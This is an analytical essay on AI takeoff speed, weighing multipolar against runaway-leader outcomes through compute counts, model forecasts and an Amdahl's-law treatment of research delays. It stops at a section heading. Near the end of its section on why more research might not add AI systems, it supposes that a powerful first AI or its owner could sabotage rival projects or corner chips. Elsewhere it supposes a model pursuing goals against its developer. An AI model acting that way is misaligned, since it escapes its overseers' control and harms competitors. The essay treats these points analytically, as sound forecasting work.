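# How the pace of human AI research affects the number of AI systems and the speed of takeoff

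## The two opposing claims and what must be estimated to judge them

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and the speed of a takeoff is how long that takes. Forecasters disagree about whether it will take days or decades. They also disagree about whether it will end with one AI system far ahead of everything else or with a multipolar outcome, in which several independent AI systems, or their owners, hold comparable power.

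Research organizations are slow because people have to raise money, hire staff, wait for experiments, check the results and approve the next step. Institutional pace is the speed at which human organizations do all this. Almost everyone in the debate thinks it is low, but they draw opposite conclusions from that, which accounts for a good part of their disagreement.

### One shared premise, two conclusions

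Some people infer that there will be many AI systems and no runaway leader. Spelled out, this many-systems claim goes:

1. Companies, universities and states will go on doing AI research at institutional pace.
2. Continued research produces more AI systems, in more places.
3. At institutional pace, nobody can improve a system so quickly that the others fail to follow.
4. So no single system gets far ahead, and the outcome is multipolar.

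Other people infer that the first sufficiently capable system will have no company at all. Call this the runaway claim:

1. Research at institutional pace is slow, so a rival needs months or years to reach the point where the leader is now.
2. An AI system that can do AI research can improve itself, or design its successor, at machine speed.
3. Improvement at machine speed takes less time than the rival needs.
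4. So the first capable system finishes its takeoff before a second one arrives.

(The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over much the same ground in what became known as the Foom Debate.)

"Machine speed" covers two advantages. Computer components work about ten million times faster than neurons, and software is easy to copy, according to *Superintelligence 5*, notes for an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Copying probably matters more for research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. Faster components wouldn't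 speed up research by the same factor of ten million, because a researcher who thinks in microseconds still has to wait for experiments to finish. The technology writer Kevin Kelly raised this objection, according to *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's notes on the following chapter.

The many-systems claim assumes that slow human research holds back every project, including the leader, so the others stay within reach. In the runaway claim, the leader has handed its research over to a machine, so slow human research holds back only the followers. Which claim is right depends mainly on whether the followers' research speeds up too.

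Suppose the leader's takeoff lasts three months, and a rival has six months of work left, at institutional pace, before its own takeoff can begin. If the rival continues at that pace, the leader finishes three months before the rival starts. Now suppose the institutional pace is the same, but the rival has a somewhat weaker AI of its own that makes its research four times faster. The six months of work then take six weeks, and the rival's takeoff begins when the leader's is only halfway through. That might still be too late, since the leader is moving very fast by then.

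This also means the many-systems claim would hold even if research eventually sped up, as long as rivals sped up at about the same time and by about the same amount.

In 2026 no leading developer works at a purely human pace. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as using AI assistance in practically all parts of the company, and Google as using AI in almost all work that involves writing code. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* reports that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that Elon Musk expects full automation of model improvement at xAI by 2027 at the latest. These are companies' descriptions of their own tools and hopes, and developers could use AI widely but work only slightly faster. Still, if all the leading developers use AI, anyone who expects a runaway leader has to explain why AI would help the leader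 so much more than its rivals, and anyone who expects many comparable systems has to explain why it wouldn't.

### How developers make a frontier model

Knowing what AI development involves helps show where people slow it down. *When AI builds itself*, an account by Claude's developer, Anthropic, divides the work of making a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training, while research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next.

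It begins with an idea, such as a change to the training data or model design that should make the model more capable with the same computing power. Few of these ideas are major. Anthropic describes most progress as scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, with field-changing inventions years apart.

Researchers then try the idea in small experiments, on models much cheaper than the one they mean to build. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes the painstaking work of adjusting settings, running thousands of tests and comparing outputs. Chan and colleagues point out that a small experiment may reveal little about what works at the largest scales, although researchers already extrapolate from very small models with some success.

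The changes that survive go into a large training run, which can take three months or more. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. The result is a trained model, one finished set of parameters from which the company can run any number of copies. Developers can keep improving the same model with further training, which lets them avoid some of the waiting.

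Testers then evaluate what the model can do, including what harm it could do, and finally the developer releases it to customers. But the model can speed up research before its release, because the developer can use it to work on the next model almost immediately. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the product of an 11-week investigation by a nonprofit that studies AI risk, provides a recent example. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models whose training runs ended in July, in August–September and in September–October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A count of public releases therefore understates how often the loop repeats. Although the three runs ended within about four months, each model may have taken longer than a month or so to train, since runs can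 overlap.

AI systems now do much of the work inside these steps. Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. On more than 90% of the work, including that 26%, AI at least does large chunks under close direction. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that none of the work Anthropic measured runs fully autonomously.

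The human role in AI research is now mostly to choose which problems matter, which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach. An Anthropic experiment from April 2026 shows this division of work fairly clearly. The problem was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and methods were scored by how much of the gap they recovered between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in about a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

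AI models can now also make some of the choices about what to do next in research. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly and gone off on a detour, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude judged Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's move was already strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

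### Recursive self-improvement and the length of takeoff

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research. Some companies use the phrase for any contribution by AI to the next model. By that definition it has been happening for years, because programmers use each generation of models to help write the code for the next. Others, including Anthropic, use it only for a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. The runaway claim depends on something close to this stricter definition. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training.

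The underlying argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good expected this "intelligence explosion" to leave human intelligence far behind, with ultraintelligent machines designing all the later ones. He also thought it more likely than not that the first would be built in the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). That forecast was wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on it. A more serious gap is that the argument doesn't specify how long each step takes, so it would still hold if a machine needed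 thirty years to design a slightly better one.

One chapter of Bostrom's book tries to fill that gap. It sorts takeoffs by the time from human-level AI to radical superintelligence:

| Class | Duration |
|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries |
| Moderate | Months or years |
| Fast | Minutes to days |

(A takeoff of several weeks falls between two classes, which is awkward, since that is a length some people expect.)

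To argue about which class is likely, Bostrom used a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first the effort comes from people. After a point Bostrom named the crossover, most of it comes from the system itself, so each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next. Bostrom expected effort to grow during takeoff and thought recalcitrance would probably fall, so he concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one.

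*Superintelligence 6* uses Google to illustrate how far an ordinary company is from crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so Google makes its next improvement about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is too small to notice. It becomes significant only when the product does most of the work of making the product, and *Superintelligence 6* expresses doubt that Bostrom has shown AI would reach that point quickly.

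The classes also show that the many-systems and runaway claims conflict mainly over takeoffs of intermediate length. A lead of a few months is too short to matter if takeoff takes decades, but almost any lead is enough for a runaway if takeoff takes two days. In between, the outcome depends on the size of the lead, which is why Bostrom went on to compare the lead with the length of takeoff.

### Ability in the laboratory, effects in the economy

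Bostrom's durations refer to AI's ability. Other people measure takeoff by its effect on the economy, which can give a different result. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which economic output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be startling to live through, and it could easily be moderate by Bostrom's definition.

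*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates three dates: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when products and workflows widely include it; and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or the balance of power. American manufacturing took two to four decades after it began adopting electricity to show gains across the sector. Simple uptake can be much faster, as when ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

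The important case here is a quick takeoff inside a laboratory with slow effects outside it. Economic statistics would then change little while one developer pulled ahead, so steady statistics are weak evidence against the runaway claim. But "comparable power" depends partly on what the owners of AI can do in the world, where greater intelligence can't remove some delays. Anthropic's examples are the decades of use needed to learn a drug's long-term effects and the wait for an election that the constitution doesn't allow to be held earlier.

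### The quantities to estimate

Judging between the two claims takes five estimates. The order matters, because the later ones draw on the earlier ones.

1. The number of systems. The count depends enormously on whether one counts companies, trained models or running copies, and a thousand weak systems may do nothing to restrain a strong one.
2. The limit set by human delay. If AI did its share of the research in no time at all, people's decisions and the waiting between steps would remain, and they put a ceiling on the overall speed.
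3. The strength of the feedback. Better AI brings more research effort, but further improvements also get harder to find, and progress accelerates only if the extra effort outweighs the extra difficulty.
4. The measured pace. METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.
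5. The leader's head start against the length of takeoff. Six months is an enormous head start if takeoff lasts six weeks and a negligible one if it lasts twenty years, and in either case it shrinks if the rival's research speeds up before the leader has finished.

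## Counting AI systems and testing whether more research must add to them

The many-systems claim includes the step that continued research produces more AI systems. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a system, and the word can mean at least four things:

- A project is an organization that develops its own AI models, such as a company or a state programme.
- A trained model counts as one system, however many copies of it are running.
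- A running copy is one instance of a trained model at work on a task.
- An independent decision-maker is a person, organization or AI that none of the others can overrule or switch off.

A multipolar outcome needs several independent decision-makers, because only they could hold comparable power or keep a leader in check. But almost all the published data is about projects, models and copies.

### How the counts come apart

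Suppose a company has one trained model and goes from running a thousand copies of it to running a million. The world has gained 999,000 running copies, but no projects and no trained models. It probably hasn't gained any decision-makers either, since all the copies have the same parameters and the same company can instruct, update or shut down every one of them. (If the model pursued goals of its own against the company's wishes, it might count as a separate decision-maker. But that would add one, as long as all the copies wanted the same thing.)

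The counts can even move in opposite directions. Say ten companies each have one model and run 10,000 copies of it. Seven of them then find it too expensive to keep up, so they drop out and rent access to the others' models. The remaining three each train ten models and run a million copies.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 10 | 3 |
| Trained models in use | 10 | 30 |
| Running copies | 100,000 | 3 million |
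| Independent decision-makers | 10 | About 3 |

Someone who tracked only the models would think the field had become three times as crowded.

The number of decision-makers also depends on who runs the copies. A million copies in one company's data centres mean one decision-maker. But when a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), anyone with enough chips can run the model and the developer can't take it back, so there could be many decision-makers.

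### Projects, models and decision-makers today

The number of projects depends on which developers are counted. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, covers the five developers, all American, that Epoch AI believes had the most computing power in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's definition of a frontier developer also includes organizations with fewer chips whose models are competitive worldwide, such as the leading Chinese labs. Adding those might bring the total to ten or twelve.

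The big five differ moderately in computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures this power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. Its median estimates for December 2025 run from 615,000 at SpaceXAI to 1.74 million at OpenAI. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had more.

A standard source for counts of trained models is Stanford HAI's yearly *AI Index Report*. The 2026 edition lists 95 notable models for 2025, down from 98 in 2024 and 119 in 2023. Notable models are ones that advanced the state of the art, attracted many citations or had historical significance, among other criteria. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba made 42 of the 95. Counts that aren't limited to notable models are much larger. TechInsights' *Global AI Model Trends 2025* (2025) projected 2.5 million models by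 the end of 2025, based on those on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Many of these are small, or adaptations of somebody else's model.

Even the definition of a single model is unsettled. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. AIAL, an Irish research group that checks the training summaries developers owe under EU law, faced a similar question in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but none for GPT 5.6 Sol. That may be allowed if Sol is built on Luna, but AIAL couldn't tell whether it is.

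Nobody seems to publish a count of independent decision-makers, and the number could reasonably be put anywhere from two to about a dozen. The higher figure treats every frontier developer as independent. But OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and some companies that rent out hardware also compete with their customers. SpaceX, for example, now rents computing capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and Google alone owns about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. A company that can cut off a developer's access to chips has some power to overrule it, although contracts and courts would make that harder.

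Governments could reduce the number further. About 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If each government took over the projects on its territory, two decision-makers would control most of the world's AI computing power, however many models and companies there were.

### How many copies a stock of chips can run

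One can estimate running copies by asking how much text a company's chips can produce. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* provides most of the numbers for OpenAI in 2025:

1. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, as opposed to training them or doing experiments.
2. Those chips could perform about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day at realistic efficiency.
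3. GPT-5, then the company's main model, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token (a piece of text, usually a bit shorter than a word). That allows very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined this with an estimate from ChatGPT's message traffic and arrived at a median of about 19 trillion.
4. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is 220 million a second. At 35 tokens a second per copy, that makes about 6 million copies running at once.

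Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the speed in step 4 as the minimum that users expect. By December 2025, OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents and used roughly half of its computing power to run models. At the same output per chip, that would give about 11 million copies.

The figures of six million and 11 million are less definite than they look, because a company can choose between many slow copies and fewer fast ones. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the hardware part of a detailed scenario about the next few years, estimates that 1,000 imagined future chips could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The second option produces far less in total, but each copy runs thirty times as fast, which might suit a research problem whose steps must be done in order. AI 2027 forecasts that one leading company will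 have about 300,000 copies doing research in early 2027, each at 230 tokens a second.

A count of copies also differs from a count of human equivalents. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents into workers in several ways, and the answers are far apart:

| Basis for one worker's day | Number of workers |
|---|---|
| The computing power of a human brain, at 10¹⁵ operations a second | About 100,000 |
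| The tokens GPT-5 uses on software tasks that take a person eight hours (0.8 to 8 million) | 2.4 to 24 million |
| The speed of human thought, at 240,000 tokens per eight-hour day | About 80 million |

Epoch AI combined the last two methods and got a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do. Because the interval is so wide, any argument that depends on the difference between one million and ten million workers is weak.

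For the world as a whole, Epoch AI estimated the output of every Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chip, about 3.4 million of them at the end of 2025, if they all ran the same large open model. They could produce 20 billion tokens a second when each request contains 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million when it contains 128,000. At 35 tokens a second, that is at most 570 million copies or 14 million. Long inputs are normal for AI agents, so the lower figure is probably more relevant to research. (These chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.)

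Actual traffic suggests that millions of copies at one large company is a believable figure. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google's models were handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for outside developers in October 2026. If eight in nine of those tokens were input, the models were generating about 59 million tokens a second, enough for 1.7 million copies at the same speed. That count leaves out Google's own products, which would raise it.

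The number of AI copies is also growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from early 2026 in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, predicts that the effective workforces of the leading labs will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. That would greatly increase the number of AI researchers without adding any new projects.

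### Forecasts of how many models there will be

Governments have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a rough sign of how capable and risky the model is. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US export rule, since withdrawn, set its threshold at 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed those thresholds. They project the total computing power that will go into training each year, then divide it among training runs of different sizes, following the pattern of earlier years.

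One forecast is that between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 with more than 10²⁶ (both are 90% intervals). These counts depend heavily on how training compute is divided among runs of different sizes. If the largest run takes 10% of a year's training compute, at most ten runs can be that big. If it takes a third, at most three can, even if hundreds of organizations know how to do one.

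The number of models above a fixed threshold of training compute rises partly because the whole field uses more compute over time. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* found 11 models above 10²³ operations in 2020 and 81 in 2024, when 10²³ was no longer near the frontier. Kumar and Manning therefore also counted models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast for that group is only 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with hardly any growth. This count is more useful for questions about rivals, but it may still be too high because one developer can make several of the models.

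Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches similar results with a somewhat different method. It projects the size of the largest training run each year from investment, chip prices and training time, then samples the sizes of that year's other models from the historical distribution. Its median projection is about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. If the total doubles each year, it will be about 120 at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range.

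In Epoch AI's pessimistic scenario, which is more informative about the many-systems claim, investment levels off and only one or two developers keep spending at the top level, so just three models a year come near the frontier. There are still 61 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2030. The number of models above that threshold could thus rise from almost nothing to 61 while the number of leading projects fell to one or two.

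As far as anyone can check, the forecasts have held up reasonably well. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10²⁵ operations and another 22 that it couldn't rule out, with the newest entries dating from mid-2025. The 33 accumulated at about 15 a year, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023. Developers would have to add about 20 a year from mid-2025, a modest increase, to reach Kumar and Manning's lower figure of 103 by the end of 2028, and nearly 80 a year to reach the upper figure of 306.

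The median scenario in Epoch AI's projection assumes that the number of notable models with known training compute grows by 18% a year. That assumption looks less reliable now that Stanford's count of all notable models has fallen two years in a row. The two counts cover slightly different sets of models, and Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database, so part of the fall may disappear. The assumption is also getting harder to check because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose key details of how they train their largest models.

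These forecasts could also be correct but become irrelevant, because they count new training runs and ignore further training of existing models. In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading company does no large training run from scratch in 2027 and puts at least 90% of its training compute into improving its existing model. The count for that company would not rise, even though AI progress would be the fastest in history.

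### Why more research would add systems

More research will almost certainly lead to more models at any fixed level of ability and more running copies, but not necessarily to more frontier projects or more independent decision-makers. Many of the arguments about whether more research inevitably means more AI systems refer to different counts, so most of them can be right at the same time.

The broadest argument for inevitability is Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, in *Superintelligence*. It holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If human-level AI is possible and research continues, somebody will therefore build it. But the conjecture doesn't specify when, or how many builders there will be. One project that trained one model would satisfy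 it, so it doesn't show that continued research must produce a second system. It is also hard to refute, because a believer can always say that a missing technology hasn't arrived yet.

Simultaneous discovery gives better reason to expect a second AI system. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the discovery of sunspots. They thought that an invention depends mainly on whether its ingredients already exist, and that once they do, several people are able to combine them. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), Robert Merton studied 264 multiple discoveries, 179 of them by two people and the rest by three or more, and argued that such discoveries are the normal case. He thought many discoveries seem unique only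 because other researchers gave up when they heard that somebody had got there first.

A list of multiple discoveries can't show how common they are, because it leaves out everything that only one person found. A bigger problem for AI is that the second developer of a frontier model needs a vast number of chips, whereas the second inventor of calculus needed only paper. Simultaneous discovery increases the number of projects that have an idea, but those projects can use it only if they also have the other resources it requires.

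Having several inventors also doesn't guarantee several owners. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. Bell got the patent, and by the end of 1879 his main competitor, Western Union, had agreed to leave the telephone business.

The cost of matching an old model falls quickly, which makes it easier for newcomers to enter. Hyperdimensional cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that individual labs make their methods about four times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $25 million next year and about $1.6 million in three years, even if chips got no cheaper. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, does about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Such gains add trained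 models, and projects able to make them, provided that the better methods spread beyond the labs that found them. But the added models only match older ones, and whether that is good enough depends on how far the followers trail the leader and how fast the leader is improving.

Publishing a model's weights is an even cheaper way to multiply systems, because recipients don't have to train anything. In 2025, models with unrestricted weights were the second most common type of release, after models available only through the developer's servers. Each release of unrestricted weights can add running copies. It can also add independent decision-makers, because the developer can't recall those copies, but it doesn't by itself add projects.

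This matters only if the new owners have chips, and there are plenty outside the leading labs. The five largest American developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a little over a third of the 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's world total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* warns that this could change within a few years, since OpenAI and Anthropic were growing faster than the industry as a whole in 2025. Somebody must also keep publishing models, because people who can run a model but not train its successor depend on the next release. A developer that thinks it has something decisive has good reason not to publish it.

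### Why it might not

Rising costs could thin out the projects at the top. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra make this case in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). Training a frontier model is a huge cost that the developer pays once, while serving one more customer is cheap, so a company with more customers can spread the training cost more thinly. They saw fierce competition when they wrote, but also a tendency toward concentration as training gets more expensive. Epoch AI's median projection has the chips and equipment for the largest training run costing $200 billion by 2030. OpenAI's whole computing budget for 2026 was about $50 billion. (The two figures aren't directly comparable, since equipment lasts for years.)

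This argument applies to frontier projects, and through them to decision-makers. It holds only if the cost of staying at the frontier grows faster than the runners-up can raise money. That hadn't clearly happened by the end of 2025, when five American developers each had over 600,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX's decision to rent some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google might be an early sign of this, or might simply be profitable.

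Another argument is that research gets harder as it goes on. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured research productivity by dividing the growth in various technologies by the number of researchers working on them. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

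So a constant number of researchers should produce fewer and fewer advances. The most direct effect would be that better models appear less often, but only if research effort grows too slowly to compensate. For chips, effort did grow fast enough, and the doubling continued for decades. But an industry that needs 18 times as many researchers to keep its pace is also harder to enter, so falling productivity can reduce the number of projects even when it doesn't slow the technology. Whether AI researchers can make up for the increasing difficulty is a separate question about feedback.

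Recent AI development shows that more input doesn't necessarily produce more notable models. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but the number of notable models fell by a fifth between 2023 and 2025. This may be because research productivity fell, or because developers put their chips into fewer and larger training runs or into serving customers.

People have also deliberately left some technologies undeveloped. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts collects cases in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). The US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about half a million people a year. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being. Biologists paused certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and resumed most of them under safety rules after a conference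 at Asilomar the following year.

These cases refute the strong version of "inevitably", that anything useful gets built as soon as it can be. They are weaker evidence that restraint lasts, since the vaccine ban and the gene-splicing pause both ended. People can also break a norm of restraint, as a Chinese scientist did in 2018 when he announced the first gene-edited babies. He went to prison for it, and the near-universal norm against the practice has kept the number of known cases tiny. Restraint could hold down all four counts, but only if nearly everyone able to build the technology accepts the limit or is subject to someone who enforces it. An AI slowdown of the kind called for in 2026 would have to meet the same condition, with far more money at stake than in human cloning.

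Finally, the first system might block later ones. The owner of a sufficiently powerful AI might buy up the chips, sabotage rival projects or persuade a government to ban them. Bostrom took this possibility seriously, and it is compatible with the completion conjecture, since people would still have obtained the technology once. There would then be only one project and one independent decision-maker, though the number of running copies would probably soar. The first project would need a lead long enough to act on, and its owner or the AI itself would have to be willing to use it. This is the one argument on which the history of invention offers little help, because earlier inventions rarely gave their first owner the power to prevent a second. Newton, for example, could damage Leibniz's reputation but couldn't stop him from doing calculus.

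### Signs that a count has gone wrong

One developer can release several models, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to count each release as a rival. Grouping the models by developer tests for this. The 33 models that Epoch AI lists above 10²⁵ operations come from only twelve developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of them. One of the twelve, Inflection, lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024, but its two models remain on the list. The three unreleased models that METR learned about at Anthropic in 2026 would have added three to a count of models without adding a rival. If growth in the number of models disappears when one groups them by developer, that growth is little evidence about competition.

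The other mistake is to treat copies as independent agents. They are less likely to be independent if a single company could change or stop all of them with one decision, or if they tend to make the same errors. Suppose a model misses a certain kind of safety flaw 10% of the time. Three models whose errors are unrelated would all miss it in one case out of a thousand, but three copies that miss it for the same reason would all miss it in one case out of ten, as often as a single copy.

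## Estimating how far human delay limits the speed of research

Millions of running copies of an AI system could do an enormous amount of research, but they wouldn't necessarily shorten the time a project spends waiting. Estimating how fast research could get requires knowing how much of a project's time is spent waiting and which of those waits could be eliminated.

### The stages of a research cycle

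A research cycle runs from an idea to a result that researchers trust enough to use in choosing the next idea. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work and used their answers to divide the cycle into stages. They described creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, as well as reading papers and talking to colleagues. Large cycles also contain smaller ones, because researchers have to explain a bug or an odd result before the main project can continue. One participant estimated that a fairly complex training method takes about five rounds of debugging.

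Six of the eight emphasized how much depends on the choice of hypothesis, but choosing one seems to take little time of its own, while engineering and debugging take up most of the day. So AI that only wrote and debugged code could save a lot of time, but people would still have to decide whether the project was worth doing.

For an estimate of delay, it helps to sort the days by what would shorten them:

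- Work that AI can speed up includes reading, planning, coding, debugging and analysis. Better or faster AI shortens it directly.
- Computing time is time when an experiment or a training run is occupying the chips. Nobody can think it to an earlier finish, though more chips or a smaller experiment may help.
- Waits for people include hiring, meetings, safety checks, code review and approvals. The decision itself may take an hour, and the wait for it two weeks.

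The boundaries between these categories aren't sharp. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, another set of interviews with researchers, found that coding time tends to be the main constraint on small experiments, whereas computing power limits large ones. AI might save computing time indirectly, by designing better experiments or catching subtle bugs before they spoil a run. Automation can also replace a wait for people with a wait for hardware, because a company may need months to find and train a researcher but can start another copy of an AI system almost at once if it has spare chips.

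To measure human delay, one would take a finished project and record what was holding it up on each calendar day. Timesheets are a poor substitute because researchers work on other projects while they wait, so they may look fully busy even when all their projects are waiting on something. The estimate should count serial time, which is the time taken by steps that must follow one another and that extra workers can't shorten. A lab that runs ten projects at once gets more results, but it doesn't get any of them sooner, so work that builds on those results can't start sooner either.

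### Amdahl's law and a 100-day cycle

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as that part's share of the total time allows. The same arithmetic works for organizations. If AI can speed up a share *p* of the cycle by a factor of *s*, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

As *s* grows, *p* / *s* shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up can never exceed 1 / (1 − *p*).

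The table uses an invented research cycle of 100 days, 60 of which are work that AI can speed up. The middle column of results shows what happens if AI does that work ten times as fast. The last column shows what happens if the company also hands its checks and approvals to AI.

| Stage | Days at first | With tenfold AI | With tenfold AI and AI approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and planning | 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
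| Coding and debugging | 34 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Running experiments | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Analysing results | 18 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Waiting for people | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 46 | 28 |

Tenfold AI on its own makes research about 2.2 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would leave 40 days, so the ceiling is 2.5 times. Once AI handles the approvals too, only 20 days remain fixed. Research then goes about 3.6 times as fast, with a ceiling of 5. (A company that simply abolished the approvals would need 26 days.)

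So reorganizing saves this company 18 days, while going from tenfold to infinitely fast AI would have saved it six. Once AI is fairly fast, changing the institution can matter more than improving the AI. Reorganizing may also be riskier, since some of those 20 days are meant to prevent people from wasting a large training run or releasing something dangerous.

By the same arithmetic, fixed delays can keep a follower close to a leader. If the leader's AI works ten times as fast as people, the follower's works four times as fast, and both have 40 days of fixed delay per cycle, their cycles take 46 and 55 days, so the leader is only 1.2 times as fast as the follower. If both have 20 fixed days, the cycles take 28 and 40 days, and the leader is 1.4 times as fast. But a follower with 20 fixed days would outpace a leader with 40, despite having the weaker AI. So slow approvals support the runaway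 claim only if the leader has got rid of them and its rivals haven't.

As Anthropic's staff produced more code with AI, human code review became a new bottleneck, and staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Anthropic responded by having an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. When the company tested this tool on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had got past the human safeguards, so the tool can catch some bugs that people miss. The figure doesn't measure how many bugs human reviewers catch that the tool would miss, which a company would need to know before replacing those reviewers.

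A step treated as fixed can also get longer. If five of the 20 waiting days are code review, and each project now has three times as much code to read, review takes 15 days and the cycle takes 56 days instead of 46.

### Which tasks looked automatable in 2024

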